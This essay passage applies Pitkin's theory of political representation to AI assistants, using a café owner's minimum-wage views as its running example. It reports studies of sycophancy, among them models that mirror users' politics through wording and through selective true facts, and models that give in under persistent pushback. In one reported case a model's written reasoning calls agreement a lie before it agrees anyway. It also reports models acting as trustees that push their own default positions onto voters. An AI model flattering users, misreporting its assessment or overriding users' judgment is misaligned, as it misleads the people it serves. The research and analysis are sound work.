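Some of the changes in the models' commentary in this experiment may be justified. The opinions in the opinion-only condition drew on evidence already in the news event, so they gave the models little reason to change their commentary. But in a sample from the combined condition, the user says he has lived in the county all his life and has seen what regulations do to local businesses, and a model could fairly give that testimony some weight. The prompt also has the model write for a user "whose background is provided below", which a model could take as a request to tailor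 its commentary. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models use a stored profile than of how they respond when a user mentions her politics in passing.

### Mirroring through wording and selection

Users' choice of words can reveal their politics even when they say nothing about themselves. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" in one and "illegal immigrants" in the other. The seven open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) switched sides in 16.9% of pairs, and the three closed models in 4.2%. The researchers acknowledge that these terms don't mean exactly the same thing, so slightly different answers could be reasonable, but it is much harder to justify switching sides on an immigration question because of the term used.

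They also varied the premises of questions, for example by mentioning pressure on public services in one version and economic growth in another. This made a larger difference, averaging 1.14 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.74 for vocabulary. But the vocabulary result is better evidence of mirroring, because a premise can contain a real consideration that a responsive assistant should react to. In the multiple-choice version, moreover, the models rated their agreement with different statements, and someone can consistently agree both that immigration strains hospitals and that it helps the economy.

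An assistant can also mirror the user through the facts it selects, even if it keeps its verdict constant or gives none. Tests of whether an assistant openly gives in may miss this. According to Ye and colleagues, Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark that measures whether models give in to rebuttals about facts. It ranks as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark whose measures include whether a model accepts the user's framing of a personal problem.

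*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to study how far a chatbot can mislead someone just by selecting which evidence to share. The simulated user starts out 50% confident that a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round, she says that the claim is true or that it is false, and the probability that she voices either opinion equals her current confidence in it. The chatbot then sees two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her about one of them. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot chose at random.

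If the chatbot really chooses at random, she almost never becomes convinced of something false. A sycophantic chatbot that has to tell the truth will report a fact that supports what she just said, whenever it has one. If she has just voiced the false opinion, the chatbot lacks a supporting fact only when both pieces of evidence point to the truth. That happens 36% of the time, so she hears support for the falsehood 64% of the time. Each such fact multiplies the odds she gives the falsehood by 1.5 and makes her more likely to voice it again. Once she has heard twelve more facts for the falsehood than against it, she is over 99% sure of it.

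The chatbot favours facts that support the opinion the user voices, whether it is true or false. If she voices the true opinion, she hears support for it 84% of the time. Averaged over the two opinions she might voice in the first round, she hears facts that point to the truth 60% of the time, the same as with an impartial chatbot. She goes wrong because an early drift toward the false opinion leads the chatbot to present more support for it, which tends to strengthen the drift.

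Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Even when a truthful chatbot pandered to the user in only one round in ten, significantly more users became 99% sure of a falsehood than with an impartial chatbot. Users who were warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and who tried to infer how sycophantic it was from its replies, were misled less often, but the problem remained. These users did worse with a truthful sycophant than with one that made things up, probably because selected truths are harder to spot than fabrications.

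The simulation can't show how often this happens with real people, because they have other sources of information that the simulated user lacks. Some evidence from people comes from an experiment by Rathje and others, described by Ye and colleagues, that separated validating language from one-sided facts. Validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more and think better of it, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. An assistant that has learned to stop saying "great point" may therefore have given up a less harmful habit than presenting one-sided facts.

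A tester has to compare the facts the assistant gives each user, as well as its verdicts, to catch this kind of mirroring. If the café owner hears only about cafés that closed after a wage increase, and the warehouse worker hears only about towns where pay rose and nobody lost a job, the assistant is mirroring both of them, even if everything it says is true and it never gives an opinion.

### Speaking for someone who is absent

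The café owner can correct the assistant as soon as it misunderstands her, but an agent that speaks for her while she is at work has to rely on what she told it earlier. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents take part in group deliberations on behalf of their users. An agent interviews its user, stores what it learns as a text, and can then join discussions by itself. In each discussion, it writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the statements the group might adopt. The user can read and change any of this later.

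Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more (average similarity 0.745) than opinions they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.649). A score of 1 would mean the measure detected no difference in meaning. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Longer user profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues think the opinions may reflect the model's own assumptions about a topic instead of what the agent knows about its user. The comparison is rough because only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that these agents were acting as Pettit's proxies without resembling the people they stood for.

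Low and colleagues distinguish two things a user might mean by editing the opinion such an agent was given: "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind". The website can't currently tell which she means. If the agent got it wrong, everything it said based on that mistake misrepresented her and needs correcting, including in discussions that have moved on. If she changed her mind, its earlier statements were accurate when it made them.

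When another participant makes a good argument that the user has never heard, the agent should keep her opinion as it is and bring her the argument. Pitkin lets representatives use their judgment, but here the agent is reporting what the user thinks, and the report is false if it replaces her opinion with a better one. The agent can change position without asking if she has already said what would change her mind. For example, if she opposes a wage increase unless small cafés are exempt, and the group adds an exemption, the agent can drop her objection. If it has to vote before it can reach her, it is acting for her in Pitkin's full sense and owes her an explanation afterwards if it goes against what she said.

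This arrangement works only if users look at what their agents do. Pitkin thought representation needed "machinery for the expression of the wishes of the represented", and HABERMOLT has plenty of it, including a weekly email that shows users the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Yet of the 91 users whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have checked, so an agent shouldn't treat their silence as approval. When it knows little about a user's view on a topic, it would do better to ask or stay out of the discussion.

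### When the assistant helped form the opinion

A more basic objection follows from Disch's point that politicians help shape the preferences they respond to. If a politician persuades the fishing town that its real problem is foreign boats, and then votes to keep those boats out, her agreement with her constituents proves little. On one reading, Pitkin saw this herself and thought that representatives bring constituencies together by claiming interests in their name.

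The objection is stronger for an assistant that someone uses every day. After a month of conversations about economics, some of the café owner's opinions may have come from the assistant. If it agrees with her in June, it may only be agreeing with what it told her in May. Her satisfaction with it would also prove little, since it helped form the opinions she uses to judge it.

*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* replies by distinguishing acting for someone, which involves two parties, from portraying someone as something, which involves a third element, the description. The same people can therefore exist before they have a representative and also be partly shaped by one. The fishermen had boats and debts before any politician called them victims of foreign competition. A politician's description may turn them into a group with a common demand, but she is still acting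 for people who can tell her it is wrong, so it still makes sense to ask whether she is responsive to them.

*Representation as claims-making* (2010) argues that theories that treat representation as making claims about people need to bring responsiveness back in. It proposes looking at how closely the claims of elected representatives match those of unelected people. For example, if a politician blames foreign boats for fishermen's troubles, but the fishermen's association and the local churches all blame the price of fuel, her claim starts to look like her own invention.

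I think these replies succeed, because Disch's objection is strongest against people who measure responsiveness by agreement. The comparisons described above instead test for Pitkin's readiness to respond, by changing what the user says and observing what the assistant does. But this method relies on the argument in the user's message being her own. In a long relationship, she may be repeating an argument the assistant made earlier, and an assistant that treats it as independent support will grow more confident because of its own argument.

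An assistant can ask the café owner what she thinks, and why, before it offers its own view. If it remembers past conversations, it can also keep track of which arguments it gave her. If she repeats one of them in June, the assistant should still discuss it with her but give it no weight as evidence.

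## Which disagreements the user's interests can justify

An assistant can listen carefully to the café owner and still think she is wrong about the minimum wage. Pitkin lets a representative go against someone's wishes only for the sake of that person's interests. To meet Pitkin's standard, the assistant needs some idea of what the café owner's interests are and whether they bear on the point it disputes.

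### How Pitkin connects wishes and interests

Pitkin distinguishes an objective sense of "interest" from a subjective one. Cohen (2022), in *The inter-est between us*, explains the difference by where the word "in" goes. Health care can be in a woman's interest (the objective sense) even if she has never thought about it, or she can have an interest in health care (the subjective sense), meaning that she wants it. People can be wrong about their objective interests. Cohen quotes the philosopher Benditt, who wrote that "it may be in a person's interest to want what he does not want".

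Pitkin needs the objective sense of interest, but she ties it closely to what people want. Burke could treat a farming or trading interest as existing apart from farmers and traders, so a wise member of Parliament could look after it without asking them. For Pitkin, interests belong to particular people who think for themselves. She assumes that what they want is normally good for them, and that they are normally the final judges of whether it is.

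Suppose a man with chest pains wants to leave hospital because he thinks he has indigestion, but his doctor has seen test results that point to a heart attack. The doctor can tell him that going home would be bad for him, and he would probably agree if he understood the results. Another patient refuses more chemotherapy so that she can spend her last months with her family. She knows what she might gain from the treatment. The doctor might choose differently in her place, but that is no reason to think she is wrong about her own interests.

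Most political disagreements are less clear than these, and Pitkin doesn't say how to recognize an exception to what is normal. Dovi's objection about identifying interests therefore matters in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitkin implies at points that constituents should have some say in what their interests are, but then turns to judging representatives by the reasons they give. But "this would be bad for you" is a good reason only if it is true, and somebody still has to judge whether it is. The representative could never be right to disagree with a constituent if her present opinion settled the matter, and he could justify anything if his own opinion settled it.

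I think the best repair is to let the constituent decide after she has heard the representative's case, provided the case is fair. Pitkin doesn't say this, but it explains why the two patients differ. The first would change his mind if he knew what the doctor knows, while the second already knows it. The rule also suits an assistant, which can give its reasons and get an answer within a minute, whereas a legislator often has to vote before her constituents have heard her reasons.

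Cohen raises a more basic doubt about whether a group has any interests before somebody claims to represent it. In 1848, French peasants with small farms helped elect Louis Bonaparte president. Marx thought they had betrayed their class interest, because capital exploited them much as it exploited urban workers, and he concluded that "they must be represented" by others. Cohen argues that some recent theorists, including Iris Marion Young, make a similar assumption. They say that representatives help create the groups they speak for, but also that people in similar social positions share interests before anyone speaks for them.

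An assistant would make the same assumption if it inferred from "I own a café" that low wages are in the user's interest. Low wages may well be good for her profits, but her customers also earn wages, and her son may stack shelves at the supermarket.

### Whether people vote against their interests

Commentators make a milder version of Marx's complaint when they say that people who vote for a party that would cut their benefits are voting against their interests. McCoy (2014), in the conference draft *"False Consciousness" and Democracy*, shows how much such a claim assumes. Cleveland's residents have an interest in who becomes their mayor simply because the mayor's policies will affect them. The claim that voting for the Democrat is in their interest assumes much more.

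Part of the difficulty is that people need things for a purpose. McCoy takes this point from the political theorist William Connolly, who argued that "she needs this" is always short for "she needs this in order to do or become that". A professional cyclist may need 4,000 calories a day, but only because she has chosen to race. Most people also have conflicting interests. For a professor, spending a few months in Europe doing research might advance his career but strain his family. Anyone who says he chose wrongly has decided for him which matters more.

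McCoy discusses two cases from the sociologist Steven Lukes. Working-class Americans sometimes vote on social issues such as abortion instead of their finances. Lukes thinks it is arbitrary to call this a mistake, because someone who believes that abortion is murder could hardly give it less weight than her own comfort. But he thinks the criticism may be fair for a man described in the *New York Times* who lived on Social Security and Medicare while calling for policies that would put both at risk.

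McCoy suggests that critics of the abortion voters question what those voters care about, while critics of the man on Medicare accept what he seems to care about and question whether his politics will get it for him. McCoy thinks only the second kind of criticism is a worthwhile tool among democratic citizens, because its critics judge people by those people's own aims rather than by a theory of the good life, and citizens of a free country hold different theories.

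This seems right to me, although the second case is less certain. Perhaps the man on Medicare thinks the programme is wrong in principle but accepts the benefits because he paid taxes for forty years. Then he isn't mistaken about his aims. The critics have guessed his aims from how he lives, and they would have to ask him to find out.

McCoy also doesn't think every claim about someone's real interests is arbitrary. A child who wants to eat nothing but candy still has an interest in getting enough calcium. But the interests nearly everybody would accept, such as health and safety, are too general to settle most political questions. People who all want to be healthy still disagree about who should pay for hospitals.

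### What people want once they know more

If people sometimes misjudge what would serve their aims, their political positions should change when they learn more. Hill and Huber (2019), in *On the Meaning of Survey Reports of Roll-Call "Votes"*, tested this in three experiments with more than 9,000 Americans. They were responding to research that compares voters' answers about a bill with their representatives' votes on it, and generally finds the representatives more extreme. Hill and Huber suspected this comparison was unfair because members of Congress know far more about the bills.

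Respondents read a short description of a bill that Congress had considered and said whether they supported it. Some also learned how each party had voted, for example that 91% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats had voted in favour of a trade agreement with South Korea.

In the first experiment, the average gap in support between Democratic and Republican respondents was 26 points when they weren't told how the parties in Congress had voted and 41 points when they were. In the second, it rose from 28 to 40 points. The gaps in Congress itself averaged 56 and 62 points, so respondents who knew how the parties had voted were divided more like their representatives. A member of Congress whose votes seem to ignore her supporters' wishes may therefore be closer to what they would want if they knew more.

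Hill and Huber give two reasons to think people were doing more than falling in line with their party. One is that the information appeared to matter less on subjects where people felt confident judging policy, as we would expect if they rely on their party when they know they need help. But this analysis used only 22 data points, and the pattern was not statistically significant.

The other reason is that information from a non-partisan source also changed people's positions. In the third experiment, some respondents read a summary of the Congressional Budget Office's analysis of a bill. Four of the five bills tested would increase the deficit, according to the summaries. Average support fell for all five, by about eight points, though only two of the effects were statistically significant.

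These experiments show that the positions people report depend on what they have been told. They can't show that the better-informed positions were better for anyone, because Hill and Huber measured support for bills, not its consequences for the respondents. Even so, the kind of information an assistant provides matters. A budget estimate gives the café owner something to reason with, while telling her how her party voted may just push her toward the opinion expected of someone like her, which is another form of mirroring.

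A legislator has to guess what her constituents would want if they had read the budget report, but an assistant can show the café owner the report and ask her. The assistant therefore has less excuse for acting on a guess.

### What models do when asked to serve a voter's interests

Fulay and colleagues, whose delegate and trustee conditions were described earlier, ran what seems to be the only direct test of how language models judge people's political interests.

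GPT-4o wrote biographies for 100 voters. Ten of the proposals were contested, and experts largely agree on the other five, which covered carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride and vaccination. Each proposal also had a reworded version in which "yes" meant the opposite, so that a model's habit of saying yes would not distort the results. The researchers used five wordings of the delegate prompt and six of the trustee prompt.

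Three of the trustee prompts asked for scores over six successive periods, which went into the formula given earlier. The other three asked for just two scores per option, one for the short term and one for the long term, and combined them like this:

U = αu_short + (1 − α)u_long

The option with the higher U got the vote. A high α here favours the short term, but in the six-period formula it gives more weight to the future.

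Suppose a model scores a minimum wage increase at 30 for the café owner in the short term and 70 in the long term, and scores no increase at 55 and 50. If α, the weight on the short term, is 0.8, the increase totals 38 and no increase totals 54, so the model votes against the increase. If α is 0.2, the totals are 62 and 51, and it votes in favour. The model's predictions about her life are the same in both cases. Its vote depends on how much she should give up now for later benefit, which on Pitkin's view is normally for her to judge.

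On contested proposals, all four models voted in line with their own default positions more often when acting as long-term trustees than when acting as delegates. Agreement rose from 65% to 78% for Claude Haiku and from 62% to 73% for GPT-4o mini, in addition to the increases already reported for Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o.

On the five proposals on which experts agree, three of the models moved toward the experts overall. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% of the voters to nearly all of them. The exception was GPT-4o mini, whose agreement with the experts on tariffs fell from 64% to 3%. Its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food also changed with the wording of the proposal. Fulay and colleagues suspect that it wasn't capable enough to produce reliable scores.

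The movement toward experts is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems, because every model's default position on these five proposals already matched the expert view. A model that drifted toward its default would also have moved toward the experts, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the models followed the evidence or their defaults.

The table shows how often votes on six contested proposals matched the model's own default, averaged over the four models.

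| Proposal | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Universal health care | 65% | 99% |
| Eating less meat for the environment | 65% | 96% |
| Government housing for homeless people | 66% | 95% |
| More immigration | 59% | 92% |
| Race and gender as factors in hiring and admissions | 62% | 68% |
| Stricter regulation of abortion | 57% | 64% |

Universal health care might benefit many of the voters, but a fair estimate for a hundred very different people should usually find some who would lose because they would pay more in tax than they got back. More immigration seems even less likely to be good for nearly all of them. To find the default positions, the researchers had asked each model whether a proposal would benefit society as a whole. The models may have given much the same answer when asked about a particular voter, without taking much account of who the voter was.

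Another possible explanation for the smaller shift on abortion is that the scores didn't strongly favor either side. Several of the trustee prompts told the model to consider effects on things like a voter's finances, social life and career, which have little to do with why most people support or oppose abortion.

Models asked about a voter's interests tend to move toward their own defaults, but not always. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default 36% of the time as a delegate and 28% as a trustee. The overall trend is still a reason for suspicion when a model presents its opinion on a contested question as good for the user.

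The experiment covered only American politics, and newer models could do better or worse than the ones it tested. The larger models generally showed bigger gaps between their delegate and trustee votes, so greater capability alone may not solve the problem. Fulay and colleagues presented the final version at a conference in March 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models or real voters.

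### Four disagreements with the café owner

Suppose the café owner explains her opposition to a higher minimum wage by making four statements:

1. "The minimum wage here hasn't gone up in twenty years."
2. "If it goes up, the cafés in this town will cut jobs."
3. "Even if nobody lost a job, the government has no business deciding what two adults can agree on."
4. "If we have to have a minimum wage, it should be the same for everyone, so they should scrap the lower rate for under-21s."

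Suppose also that the assistant's default position is that the minimum wage should go up, and it disagrees with something in each statement. Whether it can appeal to her interests depends on which statement it contradicts.

The first statement is about a settled fact. If the state has raised its minimum wage three times in the past twenty years, the assistant should tell her. Accurate information is in her interest, and she could embarrass herself by repeating the claim at a town meeting. The assistant can correct her without taking any view about how she should live, and it would correct the warehouse worker in the same way if he made the same mistake.

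But the correction applies only to the fact. She can learn about the three increases and still oppose a fourth just as strongly. It is easy to extend the correction too far, as some of the "expert consensus" proposals used by Fulay and colleagues show. One would require children to be vaccinated to attend public schools. Someone can accept everything doctors say about vaccines and still object to keeping unvaccinated children out of school. Another concerns tariffs. Most economists think free trade makes a country richer, but a steelworker whose mill would close without a tariff may be right that the tariff is good for him.

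The café owner's second statement is a prediction that economists dispute. Her interest in accurate information includes knowing how uncertain the prediction is, so the assistant can disagree with how confident she is. For example, it can say that the effect on jobs probably depends on how large the increase is and what local cafés already pay. If it thinks the evidence leans against her, it can also say so and say how strongly. But the fact that she would benefit from knowing the truth doesn't show that the assistant's view is correct.

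Her interests affect whether the assistant should raise the matter. Suppose she is about to turn down a good lease because she is certain the increase will force her to lay people off. She could lose a lot if she is wrong, so the assistant should mention its doubts even if she hasn't asked. The lease gives it a stronger reason to speak up, but shouldn't make it more confident about what will happen to jobs.

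An assistant can easily pass off its default position as caution about the evidence. It might question the café owner's prediction but not the warehouse worker's equally confident prediction that nobody will lose a job. Even if everything it told the café owner were true, it would still be pushing both of them toward a higher minimum wage. Her interest in accuracy justifies questioning her prediction only if the assistant also questions his as much as the evidence warrants.

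The third statement is a value judgment, and she has said that the number of lost jobs wouldn't change it. The assistant could ask whether she means that. She may object to government involvement because she expects governments to make such decisions badly. Part of her view would then be a prediction, and the assistant could discuss it as one. If she does mean it, no fact about wages will show that she is wrong.

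If the assistant told the café owner that she would be better off with a different view of government, it would only be disguising the model's default position as an appeal to her interests. Following Connolly, we can ask what she would need the different view for. She hasn't named any purpose, so it would have to come from the model or its developer. Her principle also isn't mainly about her own welfare. McCoy points out that people who want to sacrifice themselves for someone else aren't mistaken about what is good for them, because their own good isn't their aim. The same is true of the café owner, who would keep her view of government even if a higher minimum wage brought her more customers.

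The assistant still doesn't have to hide a different opinion. If she asks what it thinks, it can say that it leans the other way because a worker with no savings isn't really free to turn down a bad wage. It may say this because she asked, and it should present it as its own view on a question where thoughtful people differ, without suggesting that it knows better than she does what is good for her.

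Some value judgments call for an objection for reasons unrelated to the user's interests. Suppose the user said that immigrants deserve less pay than other people for the same work. The assistant could object because of what she owes those workers, but it would be dishonest to say it was objecting for her own good. Pitkin's formula for people who act on behalf of others doesn't cover this reason, so an assistant that contradicted users only when the formula justified it would stay silent in cases where it should object.

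The fourth statement conflicts with the café owner's stated concern about keeping her two youngest employees. If both are under 21 and on the lower rate, scrapping that rate would raise what she has to pay them. The assistant can say, "You told me you wanted to keep those two on. This change would make them more expensive to employ." Her interests justify this objection to a political conclusion because the assistant is judging the conclusion by her own aim.

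She might reply that she hadn't thought of that, or that equal pay for equal work matters more to her than keeping two jobs. The assistant should accept the second answer, because there is no longer a mistake to correct. She has ranked her own values, and the assistant has no standing to insist on the ranking it assumed.

The default position can still influence the disagreement if the assistant supplies the values itself. An assistant that says "You're a small business owner, so you must care about keeping costs down" is telling the user what she ought to want, much as Marx did with the peasants. The assistant also needs to be sure that the conflict is real. Scrapping the lower rate would raise the cost of two employees on that rate, which is close to arithmetic. But if the assistant told her that a higher minimum wage would protect their jobs by bringing in more customers, it would be relying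 on another disputed prediction and would have to say so.

Nearly everyone holds political opinions that are in some tension with their other values. An assistant that points out the tension only when it disagrees with the conclusion will move its users toward its default position, even if every objection it makes is sound. A tester could check for this by writing equally inconsistent arguments for and against a higher minimum wage and counting how often the assistant mentions the inconsistency in each.

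## How much disagreement counts as persistent

Pitkin objects to representatives who are persistently at odds with the people they represent, and a single disagreement is weak evidence of that. If the assistant tells the café owner once that the minimum wage should go up, she can't know whether it tends to side against people like her. She would have to see what it says over time or to other people.

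An assistant's disagreement could persist in three ways. It could contradict a café owner about the minimum wage repeatedly in one conversation. It could contradict her on the minimum wage, rent control, immigration and most other subjects she raises over a year. Or it could contradict conservatives much more often than progressives, even if no single user notices the pattern.

### When a user keeps pushing

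Suppose the café owner answers the assistant's "no" by saying she still thinks it is wrong. The assistant can fail her by giving in for no reason, or by refusing to change its answer no matter what she says.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give in to a persistent user. A language model played a stubborn user who believed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, or who took a stereotype for granted. This simulated user argued with each tested model for up to 25 turns. Within five turns, GPT-5.6 Terra failed to hold the correct position on 25% of the false beliefs and none of the stereotypes. Within 25 turns, it failed on 65% of the false beliefs and 20% of the stereotypes. Over the same turns, Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate rose from 51% to 97% on the false beliefs and from 41% to 62% on the stereotypes. In a few of the failures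 on false beliefs, the model was wrong from the start.

The simulated user had to bring a new argument every turn, but nearly all the tactics it could choose from were fallacies. An argument therefore has to be relevant as well as new to justify yielding. Emotional appeals were the most effective, weakening the model's position on 44.3% of the turns that used them, compared with 21.6% for plain pushback.

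Some models write out their reasoning before they reply. In the failures Tang and colleagues could check, that reasoning still contained the correct position 50% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and the type of question. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro described agreement as a lie in its reasoning and then agreed. This isn't responsiveness in Pitkin's sense, because the user's arguments don't seem to have changed the model's assessment. Real users are probably less relentless than the simulated one, so failure rates may be lower in practice.

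A model can also give in without reversing itself. Ye and colleagues describe models that soften a correct assessment a little with each turn. In one of the conversations about stereotypes, a model declined to say that people of a certain nationality are thieves but advised the user to act as if they were. Tang and colleagues didn't count this reply as giving in, although they scored it only 1 out of 4 for holding its position and separately flagged the advice as discriminatory. A tester should therefore compare a model's last answer, including any advice, with its first.

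Repeating an opinion can change a model's answers even though it adds no evidence. In the three small models studied in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a wrong opinion repeated over several rounds changed more answers than the same kind of opinion stated once.

But a user who pushes back without giving a reason can still do some good. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small models multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of the models, Qwen3-4B, had answered 66% of the questions correctly. With room for a long reply, it went on to correct 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandon 13.6% of its right ones. The change in its accuracy was

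(0.34 × 0.432) − (0.66 × 0.136) ≈ 0.057

or a gain of 5.7 percentage points. With room for only a short reply, the model corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and its accuracy didn't improve. A model that starts out more accurate has more to lose. At the same rates of correcting and abandoning answers, the challenge would do harm if the model had answered more than 76% of the questions correctly.

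"Are you sure?" is a good reason for an assistant to check its reasoning again, but it isn't evidence that the assistant was wrong. On a contested question, the assistant can at least check whether it misread what the user said.

### When a model stops listening

Training models to resist pressure often makes them worse at accepting good corrections. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), a simulated user tentatively suggested the right answer to questions that models had answered wrongly. Models fine-tuned on examples meant to reduce sycophancy accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections.

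Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how well four small models resist bare pressure and how well they correct mistakes when given evidence. They trained one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, to keep its correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the trained model gave in to bare pressure 32.9 points less often, but it was also 53.7 points less likely to correct a mistake when shown a note with the relevant evidence. Training for both goals at once reduced the problem without removing it.

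Larger models show a similar trade-off. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopted an answer endorsed by the user with how often they adopted one endorsed by a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and the source's 98% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. Opus 5 would rank far ahead on a test that measured only giving in to users, even though the model hardly distinguished between a user's hunch and a textbook. Some of its resistance was justified, because half the endorsed answers were wrong.

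Shapira and colleagues argue that we should judge a change of mind by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. This helps with contested questions, which have no agreed answer to check against. Li and colleagues make the same distinction when they count giving way to repeated prompting as sycophancy but exclude revision in response to better evidence.

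The café owner might tell the assistant that half her sales come from tourists in July and August, or that a state report found local cafés cut their hours after the last increase. Either could be a reason for the assistant to change what it says. It would also have a reason if she showed that it had misunderstood her or contradicted itself. It has no such reason if she repeats her conclusion, gets annoyed or says that everyone she knows agrees with her. If she says the conversation is upsetting her, the assistant should be gentler and perhaps offer to drop the subject, but its assessment should stay the same.

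Pitkin's word "persistently" should refer to how many arguments go unanswered, not to the number of turns. If the café owner makes one argument five times and the assistant has answered it properly once, they have had only one disagreement, and the assistant can say that they see the matter differently and move on. If she makes five good arguments and it replies with the same paragraph each time, it has left four unanswered. Even if the whole exchange took ten minutes, that is the persistent conflict without a good explanation that Pitkin rules out.

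These experiments used factual questions and stereotypes, so they don't show how often models give in on questions like abortion. Repeating a value judgment may also be sensible, because the user may mean that the assistant's facts don't affect her reason for holding it. The assistant can accept that without claiming to share her values.

### Disagreeing with one user about everything

Suppose the café owner consults the assistant about ten political subjects over a year, and it disagrees with her on nine. It gives a decent reason each time, but she might still wonder whether it would ever take her side.

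Political opinions tend to cluster, so nine disagreements may have a single cause. If a user distrusts government and the assistant's default positions favour public programmes, they will disagree about rent control, health care and pensions for much the same reason. Explaining each disagreement separately would obscure that reason. The assistant should tell her that they keep disagreeing because she gives more weight to being left alone and its answers give more weight to security. She can then discount its next opinion accordingly.

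The explanation could also be factual. If she got all nine claims from the same unreliable website, the AI is justified in correcting all nine, and telling her about the website would be more useful than a tenth correction.

Pitkin treats conflict as a sign that somebody may have made a mistake. A long run of conflicts makes it more important to look for a common cause, but it doesn't show whose mistake it was. An assistant that agreed with the café owner on the tenth subject just to offset its earlier disagreements would be mirroring her.

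### When one group hears "no" more often

Disagreement is hardest to justify when an assistant contradicts some groups of users far more than others. Fulay and colleagues found that, on contested proposals, the votes that models predicted for Republican profiles matched the models' own default positions only 19% of the time, compared with 78% for independents and 92% for Democrats. If those predictions are accurate, an assistant that always stated its default position could contradict Republicans far more often than independents or Democrats.

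| Profiles | Share of all profiles | How often the assistant would contradict them | Share of all contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 36% | 81% | 77% |
| Independent | 25% | 22% | 15% |
| Democratic | 39% | 8% | 8% |

Out of ten questions, the assistant would contradict a Republican about eight times and a Democrat less than once. We would see this problem only by separating the groups, because the overall rate of disagreement would be about 38%, which sounds reasonable for an assistant with opinions of its own.

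All four models in the study favoured looser abortion laws, universal health care, compulsory sex education, eating less meat, more immigration, a pension for everyone over 65 and housing for homeless people. These positions are contested because there are serious arguments for and against each of them.

If nine out of ten close calls in a football game go to the home team, the visitors are entitled to ask why. The referee can't answer by defending each call, because the opposite calls would have been defensible too. In the same way, good reasons for universal health care don't explain why an assistant so rarely finds the Republican side of a close question more convincing.

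There could be an innocent explanation. One party's supporters might rely on false claims more often on these subjects, or the researchers might have happened to choose proposals on which the left has the better case. The model may also have absorbed one side's values in training. We can't tell which of these is true from the reasons the model gives for a single answer, so the developer, who can examine many answers together, has to provide the explanation.

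The 81% figure is probably too high for real Republicans, because GPT-4o invented the voters and real ones are less predictable. The models seem to have relied heavily on party labels when predicting the invented voters' choices. For example, Claude predicted that a Republican manager caring for elderly parents would oppose universal health care, largely because of her party.

### How newer models lean

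Newer measurements suggest that many models still show this gap. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a set of 500 survey questions that sharply divide Americans by party. The models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. If being closer to one party means contradicting the other, the models would contradict a typical Republican about three times as often as they would a typical Democrat. That ratio is smaller than the ten to one in the table above, but still large.

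The Washington Post asked six models to answer political questions in 30 words, and a reporter judged whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* report the results.

| Model | Only left | Only right | Both |
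|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Grok and Gemini both look fairly balanced here. Grok took one side in 73% of its answers, and those answers were split almost evenly between left and right, so it would often contradict users on both sides. Gemini would seldom contradict anyone. Both models would pass a test that compared only how often each group is contradicted.

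Models don't all lean the same way. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left, while Grok leaned slightly right, though not by a statistically significant amount. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterm elections, in which models were told to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to choose when asked the same question, so these figures don't describe what most users see. But they suggest that if users switched to another company's model, a different group could face most of the disagreement.

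### Whether a threshold can be set

Any numerical limit a developer set, such as a rule that no group should be contradicted more than twice as often as another, would depend heavily on the questions asked. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested 66 models on Swiss politics. Their answers aligned most with the Social Democrats and the Greens on a questionnaire about general policy, but were more centrist on actual ballot proposals.

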